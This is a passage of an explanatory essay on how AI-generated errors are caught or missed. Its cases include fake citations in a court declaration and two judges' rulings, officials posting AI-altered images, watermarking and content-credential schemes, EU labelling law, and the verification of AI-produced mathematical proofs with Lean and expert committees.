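On 27 November, Ellison asked to replace the declaration with a version that cited real sources, arguing that its substance would not change. Deloitte defended its corrected reports in much the same way. The opposing lawyers tested Ellison's argument on Hancock's sworn claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text, because videos engage several senses at once. The new version cited an editorial he had co-written in 2021 to support this claim.

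Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law* (2024) quotes a passage in which the editorial reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. Hancock pointed to another page, which he summarised as showing that misleading audiovisual information "may be more likely to be trusted". Even on his reading, the real source supported a weaker claim than he had made under oath.

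Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the declaration without settling that dispute. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion*, dated 10 January 2025, reached that result even on the assumption that the declaration's claims were accurate and the mistake innocent. Courts apply the rules of evidence loosely at such an early stage, so she considered only the witness's competence, personal knowledge and credibility. Nobody disputed that Hancock was qualified, but he had cited fake sources under penalty of perjury, and this, she wrote, "shatters his credibility with this Court". Since she would not consider his testimony, she denied as moot the request to amend it.

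The exclusion may have deprived the court of some sound evidence, but the loss was probably small because the judge admitted the other academic's declaration on the same subject. If she had accepted the corrected version, witnesses would have had little to lose by not checking their sources, since they could replace any fakes the other side found and keep those it missed.

The case also shows a limit of adversarial checking. Opponents search hard for errors in each other's material, but they look for ones that help them, so a neutral judge still has to check what they find. The opposing lawyers attacked the other academic, Jevin West of the University of Washington, by quoting one of his books as if it opposed regulating misinformation. Provinzino read the passage and found that they had left out a later part of the same paragraph, which allowed that regulation might be justified.

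### Two rulings that skipped review

Neals, a judge in New Jersey, was hearing a suit by investors who accused the leaders of CorMedix, a drug company, of misleading them. On 30 June 2025 he issued an opinion refusing to dismiss the suit. The company's lawyers wrote to him on 22 July with a list of errors, which Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later repeated in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two invented statements to the defendants, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also credited quotations to rulings that did not contain them, and reported that judges had let suits proceed when the judges had in fact dismissed them.

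Neals's opinion attributed invented words to the parties, much as Deloitte's Australian report had to a judge. The central question in the case was whether the company had made misleading statements, and the misreported rulings favoured the result by making it look more usual to let such a suit continue. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July and issued a new one on 19 August, again refusing to dismiss the suit.

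Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, which broke the rules of his chambers (the judge's office) and the law school. His staff normally put every opinion through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this one was an early draft that had not been through that review.

On 20 July 2025, Wingate issued a temporary restraining order pausing a Mississippi law that a teachers' union and others had challenged. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the order's errors, which included the wrong parties, a misquotation of the law and four people who had no part in the case. The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order on 23 July. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law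 clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the original order by summarising public documents from the case, and that it too was an early draft that had skipped review.

Both judges called the text "a draft that should have never been docketed", meaning entered on the court's record. Neither explained how it got there or whether he had read it first. As with the new police checks after Birmingham, stricter review will help only if nobody can bypass it.

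| | Hancock's declaration | Neals's opinion | Wingate's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | The witness | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool | GPT-4o | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
| Check that nobody made | Reference software | Chambers review and citation check | Chambers review and citation check |
| Who found the errors | Opposing lawyers and a law professor | The company's lawyers | The state's lawyers |
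| Time until they reported them | 14 days | 22 days | At most 3 days |
| Outcome | The judge excluded it and refused a corrected version | The judge withdrew it and issued another with the same result | The judge replaced it |

Lawyers caught the errors in both rulings but did not establish the cause. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that the company's letter to Neals did not mention AI. Wingate first described his mistakes as "clerical", and Reuters reported in August that he would not explain them. The judges gave their accounts only after Grassley wrote to them in October. Hancock's opponents had every reason to accuse him of using AI, and they asked Ellison to make sure he preserved his ChatGPT logs, but lawyers with a case before a judge have good reason to be more tactful.

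### Why an order does not need to be believed

A declaration can influence a case only by persuading the judge, so Hancock's declaration had no further effect once Provinzino stopped trusting him. A court order is legally binding whether or not people accept its reasoning, so Goldman's likelihood ratio has no bearing on the duty to obey it. Mississippi's lawyers could see that Wingate's order misquoted the statute. They could ask him to correct it or they could appeal, but the state had to obey it in the meantime.

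Courts need this kind of authority because they could not settle disputes if the losing side could disregard any ruling it thought mistaken. Because of that authority, an AI error in an order can affect people who know it is an error. A patient has to believe a wrong diagnosis before acting on it, whereas CorMedix had to keep defending itself even though its lawyers knew the quotations were false.

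When lawyers cite a federal trial judge's opinion in other cases, its influence does depend on how convincing other judges find it, because it does not bind them. Both judges said they removed the flawed texts from the public record partly because they did not want anyone to cite them, particularly people without lawyers.

Removing the original opinions also made the mistakes harder for the public to examine. Grassley complained that Neals's new opinion did not mention the old one. In response, Neals pointed to a footnote stating that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrew it. The footnote does not mention AI or the errors.

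The judges could also substitute a corrected text, which Provinzino had not allowed Hancock to do. A practical reason for the difference is that a court can do without a particular witness, but the parties need a decision. In both judges' cases, however, the judge whose chambers had made the mistakes also decided whether they affected the result, and an independent judge would consider that question only if someone appealed.

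Readers may take some comfort when nobody objects to a filing or an order, but how much depends on who was in a position to object. Suppose, hypothetically, that one document in ten contains an invented source and that experienced lawyers on the other side would catch 80% of them. By Bayes' rule, a document that they leave unchallenged has a chance of

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90)

or about 2%, of containing one. If the other side has no lawyer and would catch only 10%, the chance is about 9%, barely lower than before anyone looked.

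### Counting the cases that courts noticed

In the best-known early case, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has kept a database of such incidents since 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Eleven months earlier it was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

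Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. A fake citation appears in the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision, so a fake that fooled both the judge and the other side is missing. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, he calls the full set of fake citations "necessarily wider".

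The database also covers some countries better than others. Vaquill, a legal software company, reported that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October were from the United States, where court records are easier to get. For Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) separately lists 100 cases, though some are only suspected.

Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts. The decline may shrink as he adds late cases. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 earlier cases, 232 more than the database held at the end of December 2025. The mix of errors may also be changing, since a reader can discover an invented case with one search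 but has to read a real one to see that a brief misdescribes it.

### What courts now require

Lawyers who sign a federal court filing vouch that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its accuracy. Provinzino suggested that they may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results. A New York court that handles wills and estates had gone further in October 2024. It rejected an expert's evidence after learning that he had used Copilot to check his calculations, and held that lawyers must disclose AI use in such evidence. *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a review of these cases by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises lawyers to check their experts' reports carefully before submitting them.

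UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one US state has changed its court rules to require filings to verify that cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. It also cites research showing that specialised legal research tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up real documents before answering. Verification therefore has to mean reading the source, since a second AI tool may repeat the error or add another.

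The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it had issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. The guidance advises judges and staff not to delegate decisions to AI, to verify everything AI produces and to consider whether to disclose its use. These are recommendations, whereas a judge can fine a lawyer for filing invented cases. The office also said it did not systematically track such incidents nationally.

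In August 2025, a committee on the federal rules of evidence published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would let courts regulate machine-generated opinions that a party submits without an expert to testify about them. It would not have applied to Hancock's declaration, because he presented the text as his own opinion.

The most specific new checks are in the two judges' chambers. Neals has put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff must attach a printed copy of each case the draft cites. The printed copies would stop an invented case, because there would be nothing to print, and would help the second clerk catch a misquoted one. But to catch the false statements that Neals's opinion attributed to CorMedix, someone would have had to check the opinion against the company's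 press releases and the investors' complaint.

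## Officials who posted AI-made images

In 2026 the White House, a Russian embassy and an Australian member of parliament each posted a realistic AI-made picture of something that had not happened. Such a picture can seem to need no checking, because the viewer appears to be looking at the event itself. Wingate's staff, by contrast, should now notice an invented case, because they have to print every case they cite.

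### Tears added to an arrest

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a service at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota, where an immigration official is a pastor. At 10:21 a.m. the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong's face is expressionless. At 10:54 the White House posted the same photograph on X, altered to show her sobbing, with tears on her cheeks (Thompson 2026, *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest*). The caption called her a "far-left agitator". According to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*, the post did not disclose the change, and the picture had about 2.5 million views by that afternoon.

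Thompson laid one picture over the other and found that the officer, the background and even the blur over the officer's face matched. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same comparison and also concluded that the White House image was a manipulation. Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that she never appears to cry in more than seven minutes of video. In the same video, an agent who was also filming tells her, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

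The White House confirmed to CNN's fact-checker that it had posted an altered image, according to TheWrap, but it did not apologise. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, wrote: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Reports from the following weeks do not mention the image being removed.

The picture could affect Levy Armstrong's criminal case as well as embarrass her. In The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman thought some people might take her apparent fear as a sign of guilt, and said he would use the picture to argue that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, did not expect a judge to dismiss the charges or impose any meaningful penalty because of it.

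### A selfie and an empty tarmac

India hosted the 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of major emerging economies, on 12 and 13 September. Russia's embassy in South Africa then posted what looked like a selfie of Vladimir Putin with nine other leaders, under the words "#BRICS is a Superpower". In the AAP FactCheck article *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake*, Summers compared the faces with the official guest list. The selfie included the presidents of Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, but they had sent Brazil's foreign minister and Abu Dhabi's crown prince to the summit in their place. OpenAI's verification tool confirmed that the company's software had made the image. The embassy was still sharing it when Summers published the article on 16 September.

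On 21 September, Jason Wood of Australia's opposition Liberal Party posted a picture on Facebook of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, walking alone across a deserted airport in the United States. Wood wrote that nobody seemed to want to be associated with Albanese and called it "a pretty extraordinary look" for a prime minister. News footage from two days earlier shows Australia's ambassador greeting Albanese at the foot of the aircraft stairs. Albanese then talks to journalists.

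On 6 October, Atkinson reported in *Liberal MP shares fake AI image of PM's airport arrival* that the image shared by the MP, Wood, was fake. The shadows fell in different directions, the plane had an extra window, and the kangaroo painted on it faced backwards. OpenAI's tool also found a hidden watermark. Wood's office did not reply to questions, and Atkinson did not report that the image had been removed.

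The White House, the embassy and Wood probably had different intentions. The White House was apparently the first to publish the altered arrest photograph, half an hour after a member of the cabinet had posted the original, so its staff very likely knew it was false. The embassy's post made no specific claim about who had attended, and most of the leaders shown had met. Wood offered his picture as proof of a snub and had no other evidence. He may have believed it was real, since other people were sharing it too and nobody has established who made it. If so, he is the closest of the three to someone who simply failed to check before passing an image on, and footage that would have shown him the mistake had been available for two days.

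### Why an official picture differs from a false sentence

If the White House had only written that Levy Armstrong wept, readers would have had the word of a government that was prosecuting her. The picture seemed to let them see it for themselves, so they could easily mistake the White House's claim for something they had verified. They were still relying on the White House's word that the picture matched what the camera had recorded.

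Most people cannot reliably tell whether an image is AI-made by looking at it. *Unspectacular Feed*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, cites a meta-analysis in which people detected deepfakes at rates not significantly better than chance. In the study's own small test, 14 of 15 viewers recognised an AI image with obvious flaws, but only eight recognised a realistic AI image of a person, and five recognised an AI satellite image.

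The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that many people would assume a picture on a verified government channel was accurate. Someone checking a rumour about an arrest may well go to such a channel, and in this case would have found the altered picture there. NOTUS observed that the alteration was apparent only beside the original. If Noem had not published the original, forensic experts would have had nothing to lay over the White House picture, and Levy Armstrong would have needed her husband's video to refute it.

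Official fakes also make genuine official pictures easier to doubt. Farid expected people to ask why they should believe the government's images of Venezuelan drug boats, or anything else it said. Once everyone knows that pictures can be fake, someone caught in a genuine one can dismiss it, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. During the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump accused Kamala Harris of using AI to invent a crowd at one of her rallies.

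Officials can also face this doubt themselves. Blavity reported that Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, reposted the altered arrest photograph in January. When she left the job in August, people accused her of posting an AI-altered farewell photograph, but it appears to have been real, according to *Karoline Leavitt Finally Tells the Truth—as She Leaves Press Sec. Job* (Olmsted, 2026). One episode cannot show that the first picture caused the suspicion about the second.

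Experiments give only indirect evidence about how far trust falls. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu in which news organisations that used generated images lost trust compared with those that used photographs. Readers responded better when an organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than to save money, but trust was still lower. To measure the effect of an official account, researchers would need to show the same false picture under a government's name and a stranger's, reveal that it was false, and then test whether people believed the next genuine post.

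### The defence that it was a meme

Dorr's reply implied that nobody should have taken the arrest picture literally. The White House does post obvious jokes, and Trump had shared a video of himself dumping faeces on protesters from a fighter jet. Farid called the video tasteless but said it was not designed to deceive. In Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, argued that people who spend a lot of time online would immediately recognise the arrest picture as a meme. He said grandparents might not, but would ask their children or grandchildren about it because it looked real.

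David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, replied that calling the picture a "meme" seemed to be an attempt to present it as a joke, presumably to shield the White House from criticism. He found the picture's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons. Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, objected that the change was so subtle that the picture was completely plausible.

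Henry largely concedes their point. He accepts that some viewers will believe the picture, and his remedy depends on those viewers asking somebody about it, which people rarely do when they have no reason to doubt a photograph. The defence is right that mockery doesn't require anyone to be fooled, since supporters who knew the tears were fake could still enjoy them. But the caption reported a real arrest, and nothing in the picture separated the news from the joke. A government that mixes the two can escape blame for a false picture only by asking people not to rely on its posts for facts.

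An embassy could more plausibly say that its selfie merely illustrated a real meeting. The code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, calls for clear labels on illustrations and reenactments. If the embassy only wanted to celebrate the summit, it had little reason not to label the image.

### Watermarks hidden in the pixels

The mark in Wood's picture was SynthID, a watermark that Google developed and OpenAI also uses. A simplified watermark shows how software can read something that people cannot see. Suppose an image generator has a secret pattern that gives every pixel a value of +1 or −1 at random. It makes each +1 pixel one step brighter and each −1 pixel one step darker, on a scale of 256 steps. To look for the mark, a program calculates

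score = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × xᵢ

where N is the number of pixels, wᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, and xᵢ is how much brighter or darker that pixel is than the picture's average. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. In a marked picture every pixel adds an extra 1, so the score is close to 1. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, chance moves the score by about 50/√N, or 0.05 in a picture of a million pixels. A score of 1 is 20 times that, far too large to be an accident.

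SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it also spreads a faint signal through the image. Because the signal is part of the picture, it can survive copying and reposting, so fact-checkers could test pictures they found on social media without the original files.

A watermark can reveal that a picture is AI-made only if the tool that made it adds one. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made test images and videos with ten popular AI tools for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They found SynthID, an invisible watermark, in files from Google, OpenAI and Runway, but Luma's files had only a visible mark, which anyone could crop out. Heavy editing can also weaken an invisible watermark. A watermark shows that a particular company's software was used, but not which part of the picture it changed.

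Detection tools can fail too. The Intercept ran the White House photograph through Google's tool, which first reported that Google's AI had altered the image and, in a later test, that the image was authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. The New York Times produced nearly identical pictures with Gemini and Grok, which shows that AI could have added the tears but not that it did. The comparison with Noem's photograph proved the picture false but did not show which tool the White House had used.

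### Signed credentials and platform labels

Content Credentials are a signed record attached to an image file, following a standard called C2PA. The camera or editing program lists what it did, calculates a hash (a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes), and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since.

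Credentials are hard to forge, but they are easy to lose because they are stored alongside the picture in the file, and a screenshot copies only the picture. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files from social media, most of the original signals were missing, though Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still identify their own companies' images. A valid signature also doesn't show that a picture is accurate. A White House signature on the arrest picture would have confirmed that it came from the White House, which nobody disputed. The credentials would have revealed that the tears were added only if they included an honest list of edits.

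Platforms use these signals to add the visible labels that most viewers rely on. On 21 September, the day of Wood's post, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files to each of Instagram, TikTok and X, and eight of them to YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files contained signals that software could detect, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | What users must label themselves |
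|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Realistic video and audio, but not still images |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | Realistic scenes or people |
| X | 7 of 17 | Nothing, though X bans some manipulated media |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Realistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered |

The rules for users are therefore weakest for still photographs on X, such as the White House's. Instagram and X, the two platforms the embassy used, did label the test image from OpenAI. But that file came straight from OpenAI's tool, and a copy that has passed through other apps may have lost the signals that mark it as AI-made.

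Labels are rarer on the posts that people actually see. The researchers collected posts with search words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and judged 43 out of a sample of 400 to be deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. Across the whole sample, which also included posts found with AI-related search words, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. About 11% of the 400 posts were deepfakes, as were about 8% of the unlabelled ones, so the lack of a label is weak evidence that a picture is real. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation.

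The implied truth effect, in which unlabelled items gain credibility, seems to apply to pictures too. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images.

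### Credit lines instead of a single label

A label that says only "AI" can apply both to a photo with corrected colours and to one with tears added to a face. In November 2026, *Unspectacular Feed* tested a more detailed alternative, similar to film credits. Uploaders state which AI technique they used and why, and can attach the original picture and mark the parts they changed. Viewers can open this history, see how often the uploader has disclosed AI use before, and blur the generated areas. A detection program also flags images whose uploaders have not disclosed any AI use.

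Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried the system on material about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers generally liked the disclosures but did not believe the pictures. When an uploader had declared an image of a world leader as AI, viewers rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.53 out of 5 and their trust in the picture's authenticity at 1.73. That is a good result if the purpose is to inform people, but an uploader who wants people to believe a picture has no reason to fill in the credits.

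Even willing uploaders made mistakes. Creators who had received the same fully generated airstrike image described it in five different ways, and one chose "audio cleanup", which doesn't apply to an image. For another image, three creators supplied links to chat histories, but all the links were to other tasks. Unverified credits can make false information look more authoritative.

The detection program does not reliably catch AI use that uploaders fail to disclose. In the researchers' tests, it detected 73 of 100 fully generated images but only 35 of 100 photographs partly edited with AI, and it wrongly flagged six of the 100 unedited originals. The altered arrest photograph is partly edited, the kind of image the program usually missed. The study was too small and artificial to show how credits would work on a real network, and all its uploaders were following instructions to disclose AI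 use.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required two kinds of mark. Companies that offer image generators must make sure software can detect their output, and those with products already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it visibly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

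Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the law but do not bind the courts, a picture can be a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone. A hidden watermark does not satisfy the duty to inform viewers, because they must be able to see the disclosure without special tools. If satire is evident to the audience, a lighter rule applies, under which the disclosure must not spoil the work. If a picture is partly a joke and partly information, the ordinary rule applies.

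On this reading, the meme defence would fail for a picture like the White House's. The White House's own picture is exempt because it dates from before August. The rule covers only AI, so it would not apply if someone had painted the tears in by hand. The embassy posted its selfie after the rule took effect. The guidelines extend the labelling duty to organisations outside the EU that post deepfakes on the open internet, so the embassy should have labelled the selfie if its staff made it. However, a European regulator seems unlikely to fine a foreign government.

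The labelling rules are looser for text than for images. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, so a ministry that approves a report without opening its references, as South Africa's did, would presumably not qualify for the exemption.

These rules would probably not require Wood to disclose anything if he only shared a picture that someone else had made. The Commission encourages people who share AI content professionally to tell their audience, but the Act does not require it. The Act also exempts private individuals who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes, even if they post them on social media. A private citizen could therefore make a fake picture of a prime minister, and a member of parliament could present it to the public as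 evidence, without either having a duty under the Act to say that it came from AI.

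## AI mathematics announced too early, and AI mathematics checked first

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had already solved them, and he deleted the post. In the autumn of 2026, outside experts checked several AI results before backing them, and those results were new and correct. A competent reader can test a mathematical proof using only the proof itself, whereas exposing the White House's picture of a weeping lawyer took an original photograph or a video.

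### Ten problems that already had solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős stated some of them unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. When Bloom marks a problem "open", he means only that he doesn't personally know of a solution, according to The Decoder.

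eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the posts that led to Weil's. The first was modest. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Weil turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, and other OpenAI researchers repeated it. Sellke had said only that Bloom's list marked the problems as open, but Weil's wording meant that no one had solved them. The bixonimania claim lost a qualifier in much the same way, when the word "hypothesized" disappeared between the preprint and the journal.

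Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published work, unknown to him, that solved the problems. By 22 October, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2025), had said that the model "simply scraped answers off the internet" and presented them as its own. This went further than Bloom, who had credited GPT-5 with finding the references. It was people at OpenAI who had described them as new solutions.

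In the police report and the government bibliographies, people passed on false material that an AI had produced. Here, by Bloom's account, GPT-5's output was correct but Weil misdescribed it. Spotting the mistake took no advanced mathematics, because a problem with a published solution is not unsolved. Weil could have opened one of the papers or messaged Bloom.

The search was still useful. GPT-5 found solutions that the list's curator had missed, so mathematicians can now avoid spending months on ten problems that somebody has already solved. Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear up the more obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Weil's announcement would have been both true and impressive if he had said that GPT-5 found existing solutions.

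OpenAI handled its next Erdős result differently. In May 2026, one of its internal models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, related to a question Erdős asked in 1946. Prominent mathematicians verified the proof in a companion paper, according to *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of the mathematicians described the problem as "arguably the best known problem in Discrete Geometry".

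### What a proof checker confirms

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program checks each proof, whether a person or an AI model wrote it, and rejects it if any step does not follow. The core program can have faults, and Lean's developers reported one in August 2026, but human readers make mistakes too. Granville's *Accepted proofs* (2023) discusses several proofs that mathematicians accepted and later found to be flawed.

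On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean catches. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains how much such code proves.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The blog gives a Lean version that looks right but is about "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

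A formal statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because Lean will accept a proof of it. If someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem typed "n = 3" instead of "n ≥ 3", they would state only the special case that Leonhard Euler tackled in the eighteenth century. Lean would accept a proof of that case without any sign that most of the theorem was missing.

OpenAI's release contains examples of this gap. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and the papers may well be correct. But a reader who knows only that a result "comes with Lean code" should expect the code to cover the main theorem about 87% of the time.

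Checking the statement can be a large job in itself. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem, and Xena reports no human who claims to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the theorem was proved. If one definition were wrong, the list would probably lack a group that belongs on it, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

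Checking a Lean proof also requires someone to run the code. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the blog's writer to look at the 13 million lines. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Few of the people who put their names to AI material in Birmingham or Pretoria had insisted on a check before doing so.

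Lean also does not check a paper's prose or references, so a paper with a flawless Lean proof could still cite work that does not exist. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems stay hard even if an approximate answer will do. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and its citations "often irrelevant and confusing" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

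### A committee that tested the announcement

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists have long used the theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The proof covers the pure theory, which contains the carriers of the force but no matter. That settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which concerns the theory's lowest possible energy above empty space, was still open in late November.

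OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them. For Yang–Mills, it recruited five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem, so he was unusually well placed to judge whether OpenAI had solved it.

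A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They spent early November comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. If the committee had relied on the Lean certificate alone, it would have endorsed a true result without sufficient grounds.

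This took time, and the committee kept the proof private meanwhile. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported that it was to go online on 10 November, after weeks of frustration among mathematicians. The frustration was reasonable, because a proof is one of the few things outsiders can verify for themselves, and until its release they could only wait for the word of five people.

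On 25 November the committee defended a short, fixed delay before publication, comparing it to the few days the preprint server arXiv takes to examine submissions. But it accepted that the group applying a policy should not also set it. It released the rest of OpenAI's material that day, marked each item "unassessed" and listed the problems it knew of. Physicists could then read the proofs without mistaking their release for the committee's endorsement.

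### Reading a proof and rerunning a search

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, has shared two proofs of the same conjecture, one by people and one by AI. The conjecture, which he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, concerns polynomials of degree d that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. They proposed that if the number varies appreciably from string to string, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, meaning that flipping that bit changes the number by a fair amount on average. This guaranteed influence would shrink only polynomially as d grows, however long the string is.

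This matters because such a polynomial gives the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes". A classical computer can imitate the algorithm by reading the most influential bit, then the next, and so on. Quantum computers therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs with vastly fewer reads of the data than classical computers need.

In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson told his readers about it in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, but he also said that nobody had yet reviewed it and that he had not studied it carefully, so they knew how much he had checked. The proof was 19 pages long, looked clear and used all the concepts he expected a proof to need, but it turned out to be wrong. Aaronson was as well qualified as anyone to judge whether it looked plausible, so his mistake shows how little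 an expert's impression is worth without a careful reading.

David Turturean found the 2026 proof with a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence and a non-public Anthropic model. This time there was a Lean certificate, and four theorists at MIT and Stanford worked through the argument and rewrote it for human readers. They disclose in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) that they used Anthropic's public models to do so and that neither company paid them. Aaronson (2026) later added a plain summary to his announcement, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, confirming that an AI had solved the problem but cautioning that the result does not end the prospect of quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones.

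Experts have also passed on results they had not read, sometimes with careful wording. Henry Yuen had left open a problem about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players must win many copies of a game at once. After OpenAI's model solved it, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly" a Lean formalisation. Readers can tell from this that Yuen, an expert on the subject, had not yet checked the proof himself.

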